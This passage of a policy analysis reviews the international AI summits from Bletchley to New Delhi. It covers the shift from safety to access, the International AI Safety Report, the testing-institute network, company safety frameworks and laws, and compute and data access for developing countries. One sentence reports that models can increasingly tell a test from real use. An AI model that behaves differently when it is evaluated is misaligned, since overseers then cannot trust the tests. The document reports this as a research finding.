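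The new American administration, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit, is another likely cause. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the New Delhi summit that Vice President JD Vance had used his Paris speech to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". SpaceDaily reported that Kratsios, who led the American delegation, also called the summit's change of name from "Safety" to "Impact" a positive development and criticised "risk-focused obsessions".

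American pressure explains the omission of risk from the New Delhi text better than it explains the brevity of the Paris paragraph. The Paris paragraph was in the draft before Vance spoke, and the United States declined to endorse the statement anyway, so French priorities more likely explain why the paragraph is short. The United States did endorse the New Delhi text, which praises voluntary measures by industry and leaves out risk. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal global governance of AI. Avoiding the word "safety" probably helped win that endorsement, though the February draft does not show who asked for the change.

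A larger group of countries may also have had to accept weaker wording, but the newcomers can't be the whole explanation. Of the 28 countries that originally endorsed the Bletchley declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi one. Both China and the United States accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

Finally, developing countries had reasons to want a different agenda. A country with few data centres and almost no AI developers may see missing out on AI as a bigger danger than losing control of it. Some evidence suggests that governments in general now think this way. Organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. People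 who write to a UN consultation don't represent the general public, but the result makes it difficult to argue that governments dropped safety because nobody else cared.

### Retreat or correction?

Telegraph.ng's *India hosts AI summit as safety concerns grow* (2026) reported that some experts feared the New Delhi summit's broad programme would make concrete commitments less likely. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, thought this had happened. He told BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. The declaration does omit them, though IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a separate document on AI and child safety.

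*Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a commentary in India's Deccan Herald, describes Bletchley as the closest governments have come to concrete commitments with real requirements for technology companies. It also calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", and defenders of the New Delhi summit begin their case with the same complaint.

*Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that the many recent AI meetings have pushed aside those countries' priorities and that India put them at the centre. Singh and colleagues likewise see spreading AI and its benefits as a legitimate basis for cooperation that should not have to wait until after safety. Carnegie India helped one of the summit's other working groups, so it is not a neutral observer. At the launch of a safety research network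 for the Global South, Philip Thigo, a Kenyan ambassador, called it "timely but also late" because others had shut these countries out of the safety debate.

The defenders have a good point about harms that already exist. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* lists disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label training data. These harms fall disproportionately on developing countries, and global policy discussions rarely prioritize them. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) is less convincing when it describes the change as a move away from "theoretical hazards", since Bletchley's list included cybersecurity and disinformation.

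But the New Delhi declaration does not address those existing harms either. It does not mention surveillance, disinformation or the treatment of data workers, and it covers bias and privacy less than the Bletchley declaration, which was supposedly focused on future risks. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that solidarity and social impact were never central to the summits and now seem "fully sidelined", even with a host from the Global South.

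Governments could have addressed both safety and wider access, as the Seoul ministers had done in one statement. India was supporting thirteen AI safety projects at home, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The council argued that safety had to be fundamental to India's aims, and gave the example of a tool that advises smallholder farmers on pests and crops, where a bad answer could cause a family to lose its harvest. A sentence about that kind of failure would have suited a summit on development, and governments could have endorsed it without believing in rogue AI.

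## What came of the promises on risk?

Governments now have the shared scientific report they asked for at Bletchley and the network of testing institutes they hoped for at Seoul. Most of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks have done so, though many of the frameworks are vague. Governments do not seem to have proposed the common risk thresholds their ministers planned to have ready for Paris.

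### The scientific report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on what the most capable models can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. The series began with a mandate from the leaders at Bletchley, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), just under two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

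Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly report. They therefore added shorter "Key Updates", released on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 30 people who write the report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior academics, companies, campaign groups, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers consider the comments but make the final decisions about the text. Governments have more control over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

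Britain still does much of the organising through its AI Security Institute, which shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated experts to the panel, including China, India and Kenya. The United States is not on the list, although American developers produced almost two thirds of the world's notable models in 2024 and many researchers at American universities worked on the report. The report doesn't recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for such different governments to support it.

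The second edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. It also reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, which closely matches a danger the Seoul ministers had described. Bengio and colleagues also found that testing before release had become harder because models can more often tell a test from real use.

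A policy based on the report is much harder to find. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents it as scientific information for policymakers, which is official approval but not a decision based on its findings. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" in his foreword to the 2026 edition, but the New Delhi declaration, dated sixteen days later, left safety out.

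Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released its own preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### The network of institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the leaders at Seoul stated their intent to cooperate on safety science. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024) lists institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership had not changed by mid-2026, and it does not include China or India.

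The founders had little guidance. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* pointed out that the Seoul agreement left each government to decide for itself what its institute should do.

The institutes chose to test models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, in time for the San Francisco launch. Later exercises covered more languages and tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises were mainly trials of testing methods. Two laboratories can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores, perhaps because one gives the model more time to reason or marks partly correct answers more generously. Until the institutes resolve such differences, governments have little reason to rely on each other's results.

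In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. It also followed a trend, as Britain had renamed its own institute that February and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

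The new name describes the work fairly. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that members met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and had by then completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance tells outside evaluators how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, decide what records to keep, and draw out the best performance a model is capable of. The last point matters because a tester who gives up too early may declare a dangerous model harmless.

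Individual members also published advice. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or let a developer train a model on the test. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision their results will inform.

This work is useful, and it helps provide what the Seoul leaders wanted, which was evidence that a second laboratory can reproduce. But the first common guide came about two years after their statement. It explains how to measure a model but doesn't specify what result should stop its release.

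### The missing thresholds

The thresholds were meant to define what should stop a release. The Paris statement mentioned no proposals for them. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reviewed how developers and governments manage AI risk. They described thresholds that companies had set for themselves, along with some legal rules, but no thresholds that states had agreed on together.

The ministers may have picked the hardest item on the list. A joint threshold would have required governments to agree on how much danger is acceptable, which Bengio and colleagues expect to vary between regions. It would also have obliged the few governments with frontier developers to act when one of their own companies exceeded it.

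Companies' thresholds have partly filled the gap, but they are not a common standard. Bengio and colleagues compared twelve developers' frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Five of the companies have a level called "High", but its consequences differ considerably between them.

| Company | What happens when a model reaches "High" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company requires safeguards and security controls |
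| Microsoft | The company reviews the model further and applies mitigations |
| Cohere | The company keeps its usual controls and adapts further mitigations to how the model is used |
| Meta | The company does not release the model |
| Naver | The company does not deploy the system |

The companies also define the level differently, so a model that is "High" at Meta might not be "High" at OpenAI. An official who reads that a new model has reached "High" therefore doesn't learn much without also reading the company's own document.

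Few of these thresholds are numerical. AI companies mostly use words such as "severe", whereas a nuclear regulator can ask that a reactor suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's judgment of acceptable risk before it releases a model.

Some laws do set numerical thresholds, but for the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier developers applies above 10^26. Anyone with the training records can check such a figure, but it measures a model's size and is only a rough indicator of its danger. It is also becoming less reliable, because developers can now improve a finished model by letting it use more computation for each answer.

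Governments can also intervene case by case, as the United States did in 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. These requests had more immediate force than any summit text, but they were one government's decisions about its own companies. Other countries whose citizens would use the models, or be attacked with them, had no agreed standard to invoke.

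### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the official text. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The companies had until the Paris summit to publish frameworks setting this out.

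Some observers did not expect much to follow. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the commitments close to the best possible, but complained that people paid almost no attention to the content of companies' existing safety plans or to whether companies followed them.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories.

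Six or eight of the twenty companies failed to publish a framework, depending on whether IBM and Samsung are included. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures. Both counts include all three Chinese signatories, though Bengio and colleagues note that 17 Chinese companies made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

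A company could also publish a framework and still fall short of its promise. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, said that most of the original signatories had not fully met the commitments. It named Meta and xAI alongside Mistral.

### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. They based the criteria largely on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Some criteria concern finding and analysing risks, while others concern safeguards and who in the company is responsible for them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

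Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. The companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk against what competitors' models could already do, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

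The median score of 18 per cent measures how closely companies' documents meet the standards of much older industries, not the share of their Seoul promises that they kept. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 per cent. At least one AI company had already accepted each of those provisions, so inexperience cannot fully explain the low scores.

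The study graded only what companies wrote, so the grades don't measure how careful the companies are in practice. The grades also involve judgment, and the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of that framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

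Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at companies' conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but they studied a different pledge. It consisted of eight commitments that the Biden administration first obtained in July 2023, before any of the summits. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

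The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may be unfair, because companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights, and the pledge did not require them to. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge, which did not require anyone to monitor the companies or report on their progress.

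The two averages are not comparable, because one measures what companies could show they had done and the other measures the quality of what they had written. But ten companies made both pledges, and the White House results are a reason not to assume that companies follow the frameworks they publish.

### From pledge to law

When the companies made their promises at Seoul, Bengio welcomed them but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany them (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Some regulation followed within two years.

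The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in 2025, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. A signatory with such a model must give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a safety framework that meets set criteria. Companies had promised this kind of document at Seoul.

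Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025. Mistral signed, though it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Meta had published its framework but is not among the signatories they list. A company's record on a voluntary promise is evidently a poor guide to how it will respond to a regulator.

In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

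The California law makes some of the promises enforceable, but the company still writes the rules it can be fined for breaking. A prosecutor could have a case against a company that broke a promise to pause development at a given test score, but there may be nothing to enforce if the company promised only to consider pausing where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious company lawyer might respond by making the framework vaguer.

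South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit together. South Korea has since passed a general AI law, with requirements for systems used in critical sectors. Britain's present government promised in 2024 to regulate the most advanced models, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues reviewed its record in 2025.

### What would have happened without the summits?

The scientific report has the clearest link to a summit, because the governments at Bletchley commissioned it. The UN might eventually have produced a similar report without the summit, but its own panel released its first findings more than two years after the interim version of the Bletchley report.

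The case for crediting the summits with the network of testing institutes is weaker. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain's institute and the Bletchley summit as two responses to the same worry, which grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Britain would probably have set up a testing institute without a summit, and the United States might have too. The summits seem to have mattered more for countries with no frontier AI developers, such as Kenya, and for the decision to join the institutes in a network.

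The dates of the company frameworks are mixed evidence on whether the summits prompted them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published detailed policies before the Seoul summit. The first dates from September 2023, before even the Bletchley summit, so the leading companies, whose frameworks probably matter most, did not need a summit to start.

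The other nine published their frameworks after Seoul. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The Seoul summit probably persuaded some companies to write a framework, or at least to finish one, though it had less influence over what they put in it. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report within six months what it did to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether the pledge changed anything.

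The summits had less influence on the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the first summit. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, a California legislator introduced a bill requiring safety protocols from large developers. The governor vetoed it that September. By the time the 2025 law passed, many of the companies it covered were already publishing frameworks. That may have made the requirement easier to accept, since those companies only had to keep doing something they had already agreed to do.

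## What do the declarations say about compute, datasets and testbeds for developing countries?

Governments at all four summits wanted developing countries to share in the benefits of AI, but they did not promise anyone a specific amount of computing time, data or help with testing in any of the main texts. The word "compute" appears once, in the Paris statement. Datasets appear only in the Seoul texts, as material for safety research, and "testbed" does not appear. Smaller groups of governments made more specific offers in side documents at Paris and New Delhi, as did others at the UN, in the G20 and in Kigali.

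The Bletchley Declaration contains the least about access to AI resources, which was not its subject. The governments that signed it welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and narrow the development gap, but did not mention compute, datasets or testbeds.

### Compute

The declarations mention compute only once. Participants in Paris wrote that a new initiative on AI in the public interest would support projects in "data, model development, openness and transparency, audit, compute, talent, financing and collaboration", in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Nine countries had founded that initiative. The other 49 signatories were endorsing a description of a project they had not founded, so even this clause requires nothing of most signatories.

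The same statement stresses the urgency of helping developing countries with "capacity-building so they can build AI capacities". The phrase is circular and does not specify what support to provide, so either a two-week training course or a data centre would satisfy it.

The Seoul ministerial statement refers to "AI-related resources", which could include chips. In the text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, these resources are meant for small firms, start-ups, universities and "even individuals". For developing countries, the ministers recognised a need for joint research and "talent development". The statement mentions chips and data centres only in connection with energy use, encouraging companies to apply low-power chips and run greener data centres.

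Access was supposed to be the main subject in New Delhi, and the participants recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs does not define those resources or use the phrases "developing countries" or "Global South". The intended beneficiaries are "all countries".

India had been much more precise beforehand. A background note from IndiaAI listed the critical resources as "datasets, computational infrastructure, and advanced models". The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* (2025) then defined foundational AI resources for the working group on access as "AI compute, datasets, foundation models, and skilled talent". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.) In the circular, officials also asked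 governments how they might pool and share AI infrastructure, and what rich countries and technology companies should contribute.

The declaration kept the phrase "foundational AI resources" but dropped the definition. Nolan criticised the declaration for avoiding the fact that a few economies and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. India's officials had warned in the circular three months earlier that this concentration could leave many countries behind.

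Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the definition was removed. One possible reason is that the endorsers include both the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips, and China, the main target of those restrictions. A declaration that both would endorse probably could not contain much about who should get chips.

A concrete clause on compute need not have been expensive. At a summit session on 20 February, the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and can get about 5 per cent of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Her figure is equivalent to about 285 chips running continuously for a year, while India's public programme was aiming for more than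 38,000 chips. The estimate may be low, and this much compute would not train a frontier model. But Gitau had put a number on "access to AI resources" that governments could have accepted, reduced or refused.

Sharing compute across borders has practical problems. Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian philanthropists, told the same session that sending work between India and Indonesia adds a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a university is training a model for three days. He also said that many countries require companies to process data at home, which is a more serious problem. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad gets little from free chips in a foreign data centre, unless it can remove the names first.

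### Datasets

The Seoul ministers planned to share "evaluation datasets, as appropriate" through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies. These datasets are used to test models rather than train them. For example, one might contain 500 questions about medicines, each with a safe answer and a list of dangerous mistakes, which an official could use to check whether a chatbot gives bad advice.

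Only governments with a suitable institute can take part directly, which in 2024 ruled out most developing countries. The ministers did recognise that tests need to reflect different cultures and languages. The Seoul leaders also mentioned the "exchange or joint creation" of datasets, but only among steps that governments "may" take to advance the science of AI safety. In both texts, the purpose of data is to reduce risk. The only wording in the ministers' text that could cover training data is the undefined term "AI-related resources".

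The first heading in the Paris list of projects is "data", which is broad enough for the nine founders to fund almost anything from medical records to recordings of folk tales. The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "data".

That omission is odd, because some of the people most involved in the summits think data is a bigger obstacle than compute. Ten governments wrote in *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) that the lack of well-governed, high-quality data "proves to be the main bottleneck", rather than the supply and cost of compute, as people had assumed. They also favoured smaller models for local needs, since these require less data and compute. Martin Tisné, France's envoy on public-interest AI for the Paris summit, similarly warned at the New Delhi session of "white elephant" data centres that stand half idle because a country lacks suitable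 data, models or trained people.

The charter offers no evidence for the claim, and whether it holds probably depends on the job. Adapting an existing model to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili takes a modest amount of computing but thousands of answers checked by midwives, so data is the harder part. Once millions of women are using the chatbot, the ministry has to pay for chips around the clock. Openly licensed models don't remove that cost. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* points out that people who run such a model on their own devices still pay for the computing.

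Many languages also have no datasets to share yet. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues objects to treating the exclusion of small languages as a dataset problem. It focuses on who produces the language, who digitises it and who takes part in creating the data, and calls for more investment in the communities that do this work. If speakers of a language have written little down, somebody has to pay people to record, transcribe and check it. Opening existing datasets would not help them, and none of the summits' main texts contains a promise to pay for new ones.

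### Testbeds

None of the four summits' main texts mentions a testbed, but they do mention some of the parts.

Tools and benchmarks are the resources the declarations mention most often. The Seoul ministers wanted shared test data and joint guidelines for safety testing, and the New Delhi participants recognised the Trusted AI Commons, an open collection of testing resources. These help, but a health ministry that downloads a benchmark still needs a secure computer to run the model on, engineers to record what happens, and nurses who can tell whether an answer is dangerous.

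Shared research facilities would be closer to a full testbed. The Seoul leaders listed "shared technical resources" as a possible step on safety science. The New Delhi participants recognised that making "AI research infrastructure" more available could promote the use of AI in science. Either phrase could cover a laboratory where visiting teams test models, but neither requires anyone to open one.

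Regulators have their own version of a testbed, called a *regulatory sandbox*. It lets a company try a new product on a limited number of people for a limited time while the regulator watches and sometimes relaxes certain rules. For example, a bank might use an AI system to decide on small loans for 2,000 customers and report every refusal. A sandbox can show how a system behaves with real customers, which a laboratory can't, but it may not provide computers or engineers. The summits' main texts do not mention sandboxes, though African governments included them in their own declaration.

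The word "testbed" is easier to find in national policy texts. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for rigorous and repeatable testing, and told American agencies to help make testbeds available. This instruction offered nothing to the governments of developing countries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

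In its background note, IndiaAI said that developing countries lacked access to tools for testing the safety of AI before its release. It warned of a "two-tiered global governance system" in which only technologically advanced regions could oversee AI properly. The declaration contains no such warning. Its section on access to AI resources does not mention testing, and its section on security recognises the Commons without mentioning that poorer countries lack testing tools.

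### What a few governments added in Paris

The Paris summit statement announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which would support existing public and private projects and make them less fragmented. A footnote, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), lists the nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

Those nine and Switzerland also adopted the separate Paris Charter on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. In it they supported a global initiative to provide "structured access" to good datasets, models, compute, and independent tools for auditing AI systems and holding their makers to account. No other document attached to a summit comes as close to offering compute, datasets and testbeds together, if auditing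 tools count as part of a testbed. The charter doesn't define "structured access", which usually means access under conditions. For example, a researcher may be allowed to analyse hospital records inside a secure system but not to copy them.

A country that joins the charter commits to upholding its values, such as openness and accountability. The ten governments also said they would identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives, in areas they would choose, "by 30 June 2025". This makes clear who should act, what they should do and by when. No access clause in the four main texts makes all three clear. But the governments only had to identify contributions, and the charter sets no minimum, so a government could have offered a single expert for a month. The charter also doesn't require the ten to publish what they offer.

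Four of the ten countries that joined the charter (India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria) are African or Asian countries that would hope to receive such help as well as give it. The United States, China and Taiwan, which dominate work on frontier models or the chips for them, did not join.

### What New Delhi added

The New Delhi counterpart is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to "computing resources, datasets and AI models", according to NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a press release from a division of India's IT ministry. The participants described the charter in the declaration as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" that would also support local innovation and "resilient AI ecosystems while respecting national laws". On that description, a government that joins accepts a general aim but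 does not have to provide any chips or data, and the reference to national laws leaves export controls and privacy rules as they are.

Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, compared with 90 countries that endorsed the declaration, so at least 65 of those 90 countries did not endorse the charter. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) describes the charter as a collective commitment "adopted in the summit's final declaration", but the participants only took note of it there.

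"Diffusion" here means the spread of a technology into wide use. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reported that two Indian AI officials, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, argue that access to compute, data and ways of deploying AI would let developing nations become "AI makers" instead of "AI takers". Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI for public purposes, disliked the word. He told the New Delhi session that diffusion resembled trickle-down economics, the idea that wealth at the top will eventually reach everybody else. He thinks institutions have to intervene for access to spread. His objection is fair to the declaration, which doesn't make anyone responsible for spreading access, but it applies less well to the plans of the working group, which did want to build something.

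MAITRI is a platform for sharing compute, data and models. Its name is Hindi for friendship and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group with Kenya and Egypt, explained it at the same session. Countries could adopt the platform, adapt it to their needs, and add open models and any datasets that their laws allow them to share. The platform would try to make better use of existing computers and lower the cost of arranging access. For example, it could let a laboratory in one country find and book time on university machines that sit idle at weekends in another, without months of letters between ministries.

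More than 30 countries took part in the group, and Singh and Garg call MAITRI one of its two main outcomes. Neither the declaration nor IndiaAI's list of outcome documents mentions it. Garg said most countries he had consulted wanted access to AI and also agency, meaning a say in how systems reflect their priorities and languages. A shared platform might give them that say if they help run it.

They did take note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have already worked. Each project is described in a standard format, with its results, partners and requirements for money, technology and staff. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa. According to the entry, the system needs few resources, and a shared common-law tradition makes it easier to copy. A justice ministry in Ghana could use this information to judge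 whether the system might suit its courts, but it would have to find its own computers because the Commons doesn't supply equipment.

Singh and her colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of the Impact Commons, though their own think tank contributed to it. Checking new entries and updating old ones takes permanent staff and money. They also suggest adding failures, such as projects that harmed users or closed early. That seems the most useful change proposed, since officials deciding whether to buy a system can learn a lot from a ministry that regretted buying it.

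The International Network of AI for Science Institutions might do more to expand access to compute. The participants described it as a way to "pool AI research capabilities across regions among participating institutions". If that includes computing time, a climate scientist in Dhaka could run her model on a partner's supercomputer, provided her own institution joined. The declaration describes the network as voluntary and collaborative but doesn't state what any member must contribute.

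### More specific texts from other meetings

UN members had already gone further than the summits by September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. They encouraged international partnerships to increase developing countries' access to open AI models, open training data and compute, and mentioned building capacity in high-performance computing. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding, taking into account an advisory body's proposal for a global AI fund. The compact isn't binding either, and members asked only for funding options, but they did make a named official responsible for delivering them. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue*, the Global Center on AI Governance later asked for a dedicated global fund for compute in the Global South, particularly in fragile states.

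Two General Assembly resolutions had laid the groundwork earlier that year. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, adopted in March 2024, which calls on countries to help developing ones gain fair access to AI's benefits and treats data as fundamental to building and running AI systems. China led resolution 78/311, on capacity building, in July. It supports technical assistance, training and technology transfer, and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which fits China's complaints about American limits on chip exports. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, which suggests that help for developing countries is uncontroversial when countries don't have to commit to specific amounts.

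The G20's digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, that September and directly mentioned computing resources and data, but not testbeds. They said that emerging economies need better opportunities to use data and computing resources and to exploit open-source technology, according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*. They also wanted diverse and representative datasets, and worldwide access to high-quality training data within a secure legal framework. They wanted technology transfer to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves companies free to decline to share their technology.

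In June 2025, the German government and the UN Development Programme backed another text, the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reports that more than 40 representatives of governments, companies and other groups endorsed it. They committed to building sustainable AI and data infrastructure and to treating AI as a digital public good, roughly something anyone may use and adapt. Their commitments are voluntary and are more specific about making compute green than about who should have it.

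African governments were by far the most direct. Their ministers and officials signed a declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text and lists 52 countries, the African Union and the digital development alliance Smart Africa. Ten of the declaration's sentences or clauses begin with "We shall".

The signatories said they would deploy "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure supporting all regions of the continent", where "sovereign" means under African control. Universities, research centres and start-ups would get affordable access to powerful computers, and a fast network would connect regional data centres. The signatories also promised a framework for open African datasets and models, which includes collecting and digitising records on health, farming, education and climate. This addresses the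 lack of datasets for some languages and subjects.

The signatories also planned an "African AI innovation sandbox" and a regulatory sandbox under the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement meant to let goods and services move more freely across the continent. The declaration doesn't explain how either would work. A continent-wide regulatory sandbox could be valuable, because a start-up that had tested a crop-disease app under supervision in Ghana might not have to start again in Kenya.

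The text uses "shall", which is normally a treaty word, and it closes like a treaty, with "duly authorized" officials signing "in witness whereof". Yet it sets no date of entry into force and has no ratification or dispute procedure, and many of its aims would be hard for a court to measure. It reads like a political programme written in legal language. It also sets no deadlines for the data centres or the sandboxes.

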